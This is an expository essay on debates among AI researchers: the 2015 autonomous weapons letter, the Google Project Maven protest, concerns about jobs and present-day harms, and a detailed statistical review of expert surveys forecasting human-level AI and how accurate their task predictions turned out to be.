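Concern about autonomous weapons united people who disagreed about much else. On 28 July 2015, at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented an open letter about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea. EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) reprinted the text, which gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The letter excludes cruise missiles and drones for which a person makes every targeting decision. It described autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades", so it was a warning about the near future, not a report of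 harm already done.

The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It warned mainly of an arms race, arguing that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, while autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next day, including 14 current or former presidents of professional associations. Stop Killer Robots named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute (2015), which organised the letter, later counted signatures from 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other people. The number of researchers was large for a field whose main conference drew fewer than 4,000 people that year.

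Not every roboticist agreed. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech had argued for years that robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot does not panic or want revenge. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva but had not agreed on a ban by the end of 2022. Krafft and colleagues noted that one major obstacle was that governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

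Signing the letter required no sacrifice from most researchers, since few had been asked to build a weapon. The situation was more awkward for some Google employees, who learned in 2018 that their company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google said that the software only flagged images for a person to review and was not for offensive use. The 2015 letter would not have covered Maven, because people still chose the targets. Employees who protested thought that this distinction would not last, and that even if it did, better analysis of drone video would help the military to kill people.

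In their own letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees said the company should not be in "the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April, and the number later passed 4,000. This was about one in twenty of the staff, many of whom had nothing to do with machine learning. About a dozen people resigned.

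On 1 June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms but allowed other work for the military. The protesters therefore got most of the first demand and part of the second. The protest showed that staff with scarce skills could change what their employer did for a few years, but the Defense Department carried on with other companies, and Google dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025. A 2019 survey found that machine learning researchers also objected much more to autonomous weapons than to other military work.

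### Jobs

Andrew Ng, who thought superintelligence was too remote to work on, was seriously worried about employment. He pointed out in 2015 that the United States had taken about 200 years to go from 98% of its workers on farms to 2%, which was slow enough for schools to prepare farmers' descendants for other work. He thought AI might cause a similar shift within one working life, so that a middle-aged truck driver would have to learn a new trade. His one-second rule implied that office workers were at risk as well, since much clerical work is a series of quick mental tasks.

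Some researchers made bolder predictions. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said in February 2016 that machines could put more than half the world's population out of work within 30 years. That November Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years deep learning would read scans better than radiologists did, though it might take ten. Five years later the software was good at some narrow tasks, but hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton's prediction was about reading scans, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and decide what to do about unclear results.

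Experts were not generally more alarmed than other people. In 2017, Walsh asked experts in AI and robotics and a group of non-experts which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation, and the experts chose fewer. Mass unemployment was not happening in the 2010s, as the American unemployment rate fell to 3.5% in 2019, its lowest in fifty years. Ng's concern was therefore still a forecast, though it was more immediate than superintelligence.

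### Whether distant dangers drew attention from present ones

Ng complained that fear of superintelligence was distracting policymakers from job losses. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, complained in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that this fear also distracted from discrimination. She suggested that the affluent white men who dominated the discussion might see a superintelligent predator as the greatest threat because they had less to fear from the systems already in use.

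Newspapers clearly liked stories about killer robots, but the complaint that these stories distracted from present problems is correct only if those problems would otherwise have received more support, such as money, researchers or laws.

Krafft and colleagues offered indirect evidence from definitions of AI. About two thirds of the researchers they surveyed preferred definitions that refer to performing a task well or reasoning correctly. In the policy documents they examined, 57% of the definitions compared machines with human thought or behaviour. They argued that such definitions fit imaginary future machines better than existing ones, so officials might neglect a system like an automatic licence plate reader, which 80% of the researchers considered AI.

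This could happen, but they did not check whether the documents' recommendations neglected existing systems. A definition that mentions people can also still include a number plate reader. One of their examples, from the Alan Turing Institute in London, defines AI as making computers do things "that require intelligence when done by humans", and a person needs some intelligence to read a number plate.

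There is more evidence that the two concerns were compatible. The Future of Life Institute, which existed largely because of extreme risks, organised the campaign against autonomous weapons. CSER also focused on existential risk, and its *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists two of the centre's founders among the signatories. Bengio signed the 2015 letter on beneficial AI and later opposed selling face recognition to the police. Krafft and colleagues found that 83% of researchers considered discrimination relevant and 42% considered existential threats relevant, so at least a quarter must have considered both relevant, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions.

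The two best-known institutes working on superintelligence also had such small budgets that closing them would not have paid for much work on fairness. Research on fairness grew quickly in the same years, from a workshop in 2014 to a conference of its own in 2018, where Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results. It might have grown faster without the competition, but the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed described other obstacles. They said they lacked time, suitable data and ways to measure unfairness, and that their employers did not reward the work.

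The only direct test, published in 2025, was of the public. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, though legislators who have time for only one bill may respond differently from survey participants.

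The two groups of researchers also faced some of the same technical problems. A face classifier that fails on darker-skinned women because its training data included few of them is suffering from distributional shift, like the cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet. A score that predicts arrests when the court wants to know about crimes has a misspecified objective. A reliable way to detect either fault would have helped both groups.

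They differed more over remedies. Russell and the other control researchers wanted machines that do what their designers want, which would not reassure someone who objected to the designers or to the police force that bought the machine. Critics of surveillance wanted outsiders to be able to inspect such systems and sometimes forbid them. This brought the critics into conflict with the companies that employed many of the field's researchers. Gebru, who had moved to Google, lost her job there in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper criticising large language models, or take her name off it.

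## How far off researchers thought human-level AI was

Andrew Ng put superintelligence hundreds of years away, Shane Legg expected human-level machines in the 2020s, and Stuart Russell guessed about eighty years. These predictions show how widely opinions varied, but not how common each one was. Several teams therefore surveyed larger groups between 2012 and 2019, usually asking by what year human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Most of the combined 50% dates fell between 2040 and 2065. Researchers agreed less than this range suggests, because each date combined answers that were often many decades apart. Changing the wording of a question could also move the result by decades.

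### The surveys of 2012 to 2019

Before deep learning took off, many researchers did not expect human-level AI at all. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers polled participants on how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", according to unpublished results that Müller and Bostrom obtained.

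For their own survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid terms such as "singularity" that people already associated with a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a "typical human". One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human was. For each of the three probabilities, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. Their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

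The response rate was 65% among people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 49% among those at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29% among the most-cited authors, and only 10% among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the first two groups knew who was asking. The general intelligence group supplied more than 40% of the replies, and its median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the combined median. The other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The most-cited authors' median of 2050 is therefore better evidence of what practitioners thought than the much-quoted 2040, though it comes from 29 people.

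Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their averages. Only seven people answered "never" for a 50% chance, but 28 did for a 90% chance, and counting those answers as very late dates would probably have made the 2075 estimate later. The respondents also disagreed about how HLMI would come about. When asked which kinds of research might contribute most, with several choices allowed, 48% picked cognitive science and 40% picked neural networks. In the general intelligence group, 46% picked copying a whole human brain into a computer, but none of the most-cited authors did.

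Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition of human-level AI in their 2016 survey of NIPS and ICML authors. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what would be adopted. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

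Toby Walsh suspected that enthusiasts for general intelligence had skewed Müller and Bostrom's dates too early. In January and February 2017 he used their definition to survey 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* gives no response rate, and Walsh kept inviting roboticists until at least 100 had replied. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, whose median was 2039, more than two decades earlier than either expert group's.

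Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question almost identical to theirs and took the similar dates as a sign that their result was robust. But Walsh asked about matching a typical human at most professions, while they asked about every task. Walsh's standard was easier, and Grace and colleagues had said that an easier standard should produce earlier dates, yet his experts gave slightly later ones. This may be because Walsh asked about HLMI last, after the questions about which occupations were at risk. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who first thought about particular occupations gave much later forecasts.

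In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Because respondents expected going from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, defining human-level AI as able to do "every" task rather than "most" tasks should produce a much later date.

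Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, chose a standard between the two. In 2019 they asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 524 responses, or 20%. They could use only 296 of these, because 214 people had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 had given probabilities that fell as time went on, and two had given unintelligible answers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would meet the standard by 2060.

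They also asked the 352 people who had answered in 2016 about HLMI again, using Grace and colleagues' definition, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The year by which this group's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, despite three years of rapid progress. With so few people the shift could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that researchers were steadily coming to expect HLMI sooner.

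| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, in four groups | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| The most-cited authors among them | 29 | 29% | The same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 | not given |
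| Walsh, 2017: AI | 200 | not given | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, 2017: robotics | 101 | not given | The same | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 used | 20% | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | not given | 2060 | not given |

Walsh's 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, are rough because they depend on how he estimated dates beyond 2100, the latest year he offered. The only options after that were "after 2100" and "never". Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows does not fit in the table because it offered broad ranges of years and no probabilities.

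### How three answers become one curve

The dates from Müller and Bostrom and from Walsh are the medians of the years their respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues could not combine the answers directly, because half of their respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. They instead turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability of HLMI at every future date.

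The curve they used is the gamma distribution. It gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years as

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

The formula has two adjustable numbers. The scale, θ, stretches the curve over more or fewer years, and the shape, k, controls whether the probability starts rising at once or only after a delay. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer tries different values of k and θ and keeps the pair that minimises

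Σ (F(tᵢ) − pᵢ)²,

the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three answers, where pᵢ is the probability for year tᵢ. Once everyone has a curve, the combined forecast for any year is the average height of all the curves in that year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben. Ana gives 3 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%. Ben's answers are five times as long, at 15, 100 and 332 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 fits both people almost perfectly, and the formula then reduces to

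F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where m is the person's own 50% year. The median of Ana's 20 and Ben's 100 is 60 years, since with two people the median is just the midpoint. After 40 years, however, Ana's curve has already reached 75% and Ben's 24%. The average of the two is a little under 50%, and it crosses 50% about half a year later. So the same answers give 60 years by one method and just under 41 by the other.

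Averaging can also make the date later. Suppose Ben still gives 100 years for a 50% chance but is much surer, giving 10% at 90 years and 90% at 110. His curve now stays close to zero for more than 80 years, and Ana's curve alone cannot raise the average to 50%. The averaged curve reaches 50% only after nearly 90 years, although neither person has changed their 50% year. The headline date therefore depends on how confident people are as well as on when they expect HLMI.

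This is why writers quote two different dates from the 2016 survey. The averaged curve, which includes both halves of the sample, reaches 50% after 45 years, or in 2061. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by AI Impacts, the small research group that ran the survey, also gives the plain medians. Among respondents who gave a number of years for each fixed probability, the median answer for 50% was 40 years, or 2056. (AI Impacts writes 2057, as do Grace and colleagues when they compare their result with Walsh's.) The 2056 figure is better to compare with Müller and Bostrom's 2040 or Walsh's 2061, because all three are medians of answers to the same type of question.

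The gap between 2056 and 2061 comes partly from the averaging and partly from including the other half of the sample. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers from both halves by taking the median k and the median θ across all respondents and drawing a single curve from those two values. That curve reached 50% in 2058, so the choice of method alone accounts for about three years of the gap.

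The averaging had a larger effect on the 10% date. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, but the typical respondent thought it less likely than that. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 10%, the median answer was 15 years, and among those asked for the chance within 10 years, it was only 1%. A minority with very early dates had raised the average.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the method on answers from a later round of the survey. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so in general it cannot pass through three points. Most fits were acceptable, but some badly distorted respondents' answers. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried a more flexible curve that passes through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed,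 because such errors mostly disappear in the average. The more basic fault is that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged.

### Why the wording mattered so much

Grace and colleagues asked some of their 2016 respondents, chosen at random, when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 122 years away, compared with 45 for HLMI. Because the respondents were chosen at random, the gap is unlikely to be the result of asking more sceptical people about occupations.

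The two answers are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The plain medians also show respondents who were asked about their own occupation, AI researcher, putting a 50% chance of automating it 50 years away, yet those asked about HLMI expected machines to do everything, presumably including AI research, in 40. The gap between HLMI and full automation was largest among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years. For a date 20 years ahead, their median probability was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

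The questions differed in more than one word. Before respondents were asked about all occupations, they were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just considered why a machine could not replace a judge or a priest may well give a later date than someone who has only the phrase "every task" to think about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in two later surveys and notes that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too small to account for a gap of more than sixty years, and the researchers say they do not know the cause.

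We can't tell from the surveys which answer reflects a person's considered opinion. People gave the later dates after thinking about concrete cases, which is a reason to prefer those dates, but naming the hardest job of all may have made them focus on that job. Many respondents may have had no considered opinion about the distant future of AI before they answered the questionnaire.

A subtler change, asking for a probability instead of a year, also had a large effect. In 2016, respondents asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years. Others, asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years, gave a median of 30%. If the two groups held the same beliefs and expressed them consistently, the second answer should have been 50%. The wording also affected answers about nearly all the jobs and narrower tasks in the survey, and asking for a probability always produced the more sceptical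 answers. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when asking for years produced timelines 57% shorter.

Psychologists had documented this effect in other kinds of forecasting, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate predictions, so they gave both equal weight. Walsh, like Müller and Bostrom, had used only the version that tends to produce earlier dates. If these surveys had also asked half their respondents for probabilities, their combined dates would very likely have been later.

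Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In the 2016 survey, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those with one from North America in 74. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of the Asian graduates were by then working elsewhere, so forecasts did not necessarily differ in the same way by where people did their research. Seniority and number of citations did not predict respondents' forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found a similar regional difference three years later, with timelines 49% shorter among graduates of Asian universities.

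Asian and North American graduates hardly disagreed about things that seemed close. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. Their estimates were ten years apart for retail salespeople and much further apart for the full automation of labour, which the Asian graduates expected in 104 years and the North Americans in 169. They disagreed mostly about the distant future, where experience of current systems helps least. Nobody has given a good explanation for the disagreement. The wording of the question still mattered more than region. Asking about jobs instead of tasks added 74 years to the Asian graduates' estimate, while the gap between the two groups on the question about tasks was 44 years.

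More than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. They were wrong because researchers seldom had to state a date in their work, and a colleague who said that human-level AI was "a long way off" might have meant thirty years or three hundred.

### Who chose to answer

About four out of five of the people invited in 2016 and 2019 did not reply. This matters little if they were busier than those who replied but otherwise similar, but if they didn't reply because they thought the subject was silly, the results underrepresent sceptics. Müller and Bostrom's survey shows that this can happen, since the group most committed to general intelligence was also the most likely to reply and gave the earliest dates.

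Grace and colleagues tried to prevent bias from who chose to respond to their 2016 survey. They kept it to about 12 minutes, offered payment and did not mention its subject in the invitation. Afterwards they used public information to compare 399 authors who had not replied with those who had, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. Zhang and colleagues did much the same in 2019 and found that respondents had somewhat weaker publication records and were more likely to work in universities. Checks like these can show whether senior people or women are underrepresented, but not whether sceptics are, because researchers' forecasts for HLMI are not in the public information used.

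Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has led the survey since 2016, answered its critics in October 2025. Her *FAQ* (Grace 2025) is mostly about whether worried researchers had inflated the answers on the risk of human extinction, but much of it also applies to the forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, sent reminders and offered $50 each, and 15% replied. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but implied a rate of about 10% for surveys with this many invitations. A 2025 survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

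Grace also argued that most people could not have decided whether to take part based on the questions, since the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who saw questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the last page.

The bias that AI Impacts could measure made the survey's date for HLMI slightly later, whereas critics had feared that bias made it too early. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI earlier, but they were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher.

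This is a good defence against the charge that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but less complete evidence about the 85% who never replied. Even a vague invitation mentions the future of AI, and a researcher who considers such speculation worthless has reason to delete it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, which is too few to support any estimate. Two of the 12 objected to the likely consequences of such research. Grace suggested a better test, which would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see how far the answers changed. If a large sum persuaded uninterested researchers to take part and the forecast dates stayed the same, there would be much less reason to worry about who hadn't replied.

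*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who thinks machine learning is a dead end is less likely to work in it, and so less likely to publish at NeurIPS. Any such bias would remain even if everyone answered, so payments and reminders cannot correct for it. But people who work on a technology every day also know its faults, and Walsh's experts gave later dates than the newspaper-reading public.

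Grace did not claim that the dates were reliable. The first weakness Grace lists is that the predictions differ with the wording of the question and vary so much that most respondents must be far wrong. The effect of wording is better established than any bias in who replied, because it appears between randomly assigned groups within a single sample and is as large as 77 years.

### From 2061 to 2047

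AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023. It used the same definitions and nearly the same questions, so the three surveys are the best record of how opinion changed.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Every task: 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
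| Every task: 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every job: 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The figure of 2136 comes from the later paper. The original 122 years would give 2138.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year, even though AlphaGo Zero, the transformer and GPT-3 all appeared in that period and the 2022 respondents worked in the field that produced them. This stability is consistent with progress having been about as fast as researchers expected, with the remaining wait falling from 45 years to 38 mostly because time had passed. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later. Whatever individual researchers such as Legg and Sutskever concluded from scaling, it had almost no visible effect on the average answer before ChatGPT.

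The date then moved 13 years earlier in about 16 months. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, which could have changed the result, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held much the same views as those from NeurIPS and ICML. The change was also far too large to be chance among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds, and the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, although the surveys did not ask respondents to explain their dates.

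The 2023 survey showed the same inconsistencies as earlier ones. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast, which is further evidence that opinion had moved towards earlier dates. Respondents still expected machines to be able to do all jobs about 70 years later than all tasks.

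Adamczewski found that other writers had quoted the 2023 survey's date for tasks, 2047, far more often than its date for jobs, 2116, so the later date is less well known. He preferred to treat the two questions as measuring one thing. His combined curve, which also uses medians instead of averages, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. He was unsure whether medians were better than averages, and 2073 is no more the field's true opinion than 2047 is. He recommended quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year, which is good advice for the earlier surveys too.

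AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon", but they had not appeared by June 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for HLMI from people who took its open forecasting survey in 2025. However, these people had volunteered for a forecasting exercise, and HLMI there meant AI that was better than humans at every cognitive task, but not necessarily at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

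## How the forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet say whether 2061 was a good guess for human-level AI. But the 2016 survey also asked about much narrower achievements, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and many of the dates respondents gave for these have passed. The forecasts were fairly accurate for about the first six years. Since then, AI has done some things, above all in mathematics, decades before the typical respondent expected, while progress in robotics has been slower than forecast.

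### Thirty-two tasks and what "feasible" meant

According to AI Impacts, the survey described each of its 32 tasks in some detail. The essay task required a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade and get past plagiarism detectors. The running task required a two-legged robot to beat the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets. For translation, a system only had to match someone who was fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation.

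Each respondent saw four of the tasks, chosen at random. As elsewhere in the survey, half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. With 352 respondents, each task got about 44 answers, half in each format, so each median comes from only about 22 people.

A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if no laboratory wanted to. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess what companies would find worth doing. But this definition makes the forecasts hard to score, because a task may have been feasible even if no laboratory built a system for it. For example, respondents gave a 90% chance that by 2022 AI could beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Nobody had shown such a system by early 2023, quite possibly because no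 leading laboratory had seriously tried.

### A score of 0.21

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition of "feasible" gives a laboratory a year to build its system, he took the chance respondents had given each task for five and a half years ahead and checked whether anybody had publicly done it by February 2023. He used only the answers from people who had given years, since the earliest date in the other version of the question was 2026. He judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been done, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine.

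To measure accuracy task by task, he used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to write simple Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Levermore used the last probability whose date had passed, so at five and a half years the forecast counts as 10%. AI had done the task by then, so the forecast adds a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The forecast for folding laundry had reached 50%, but AI had not done it, which adds (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel counts as 10%, and AI had not done that either, which adds only 0.01.

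Every task in Levermore's table contributes one of these three amounts. Six add 0.81, seven add 0.25 and nineteen add 0.01, so the overall score is

(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21.

Levermore then calculated that the respondents would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer. He concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job" and had been neither too cautious nor too excited overall.

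The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the first. Someone who expected nine successes but didn't know which, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The respondents were right about the overall pace, but their opinions about particular tasks improved their score very little. Those opinions had some value, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, though that was a single shuffle and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. His rounding also makes the respondents look worse than they were. For Python, he counted their forecast as 10%, but a straight line between their 10% and 50% dates would give 24%.

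The score also depends on a few debatable judgements. An earlier version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, put it at 0.19. Levermore then decided that language models could explain a game-playing program's moves to a layman, and this one change accounts for the difference. He counted the history essay as not yet achieved because he found no convincing case of ChatGPT earning a high mark. If he had counted it as achieved, the score would have been 0.24. At least one person at AI Impacts also doubted the Python result. Under the question's terms, the system would get only a specification and some examples of sorted lists, but the models that succeeded had trained on huge amounts of code, which probably included the answer.

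The six tasks that added 0.81 each were all achieved earlier than the median respondent expected. Four of them involved answering questions, explaining game moves or writing code, and the other two were transcribing speech and building a new view of a scene from a video. The four unachieved tasks that respondents had thought at least 50% likely were laundry and three video-game tasks. Levermore concluded that progress had been faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. DeepMind's successes with Atari and Go were the most impressive recent results when respondents answered in 2016, so it is understandable that they expected further progress in games.

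### Alexander's doubts about the 2022 answers

In 2023 Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 tasks and at first thought the experts had got it "just right". By his count, six tasks had come earlier than their 50% dates and six later. He was particularly impressed by the forecast for the school essay, which respondents had expected in 2023 and he thought AI had achieved that year.

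Alexander then looked at the answers from the summer of 2022, when AI Impacts had put the same questions to a mostly new group. Of the tasks he counted as achieved, nine had come sooner than the 2022 respondents expected and none had come later. AI had achieved some of them before the survey. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker, yet the median 2022 forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents did no better on tasks that AI was about to achieve, so confusion over questions about past achievements would not explain all the errors. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, achieved five more of the tasks, which respondents had thought were between four and ten years away.

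Alexander suspected that many respondents had no real model of AI progress and gave whatever number of years sounded suitable. They might have said six years for any task that seemed hard but not hopeless, whether they were asked in 2016 or 2022. If AI then did the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents would look brilliant and the 2022 respondents foolish, although both had reasoned in the same way. If everyone answered like this, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median change was three years, halfway between that and no change, which would be expected if nobody answered like this and nothing surprising had happened.

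Grace and colleagues found a similar drift when they compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Respondents in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the tasks and earlier dates for three, even though AI had advanced quickly in the intervening six years. The arrival of ChatGPT moved the forecasts for narrow tasks by only one year on average between 2022 and 2023, but it moved the forecast for human-level AI by 13 years.

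But some of the 2022 answers were better. The first group had expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition for undergraduates, in 2051. The second group expected this in 2027. For proving theorems that a top journal would publish, the date moved from 2066 to 2037. Alexander treated these changes as outliers, which was reasonable in 2023, but the new dates have turned out to be the best forecasts in the 2022 survey. Google had announced a language model with surprisingly good results in mathematics while the survey was open, and some respondents may have taken this into account.

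### Eight of the forecasts at the end of 2026

The other half of the 2016 respondents were given dates, and the first, ten years ahead, has now arrived. The table shows both versions of the question for seven of the tasks and for the job of truck driver, which came from a separate set of questions about occupations.

| | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance by 2026 | State at the end of 2026 |
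|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 50% | Done, about on time |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 25% | Done in 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 50% | Done in 2021 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | Done in 2025 |
| Prove theorems for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Done in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2021–22 | 55% | Late |
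| Replace truck drivers | 2026 | 50% | On some routes only |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 1% | Unclear |

Levermore judged in early 2023 that translation was not yet good enough, and Alexander's article also listed it as not achieved. By 2024, general-purpose language models were among the best systems for most language pairs at the field's main annual contest, which compares systems with professional translators. As for essays, OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the top grade in March 2023 on the American advanced placement exam in history, which includes written essays. It could also get past the plagiarism detectors of 2016, which searched for copied passages.

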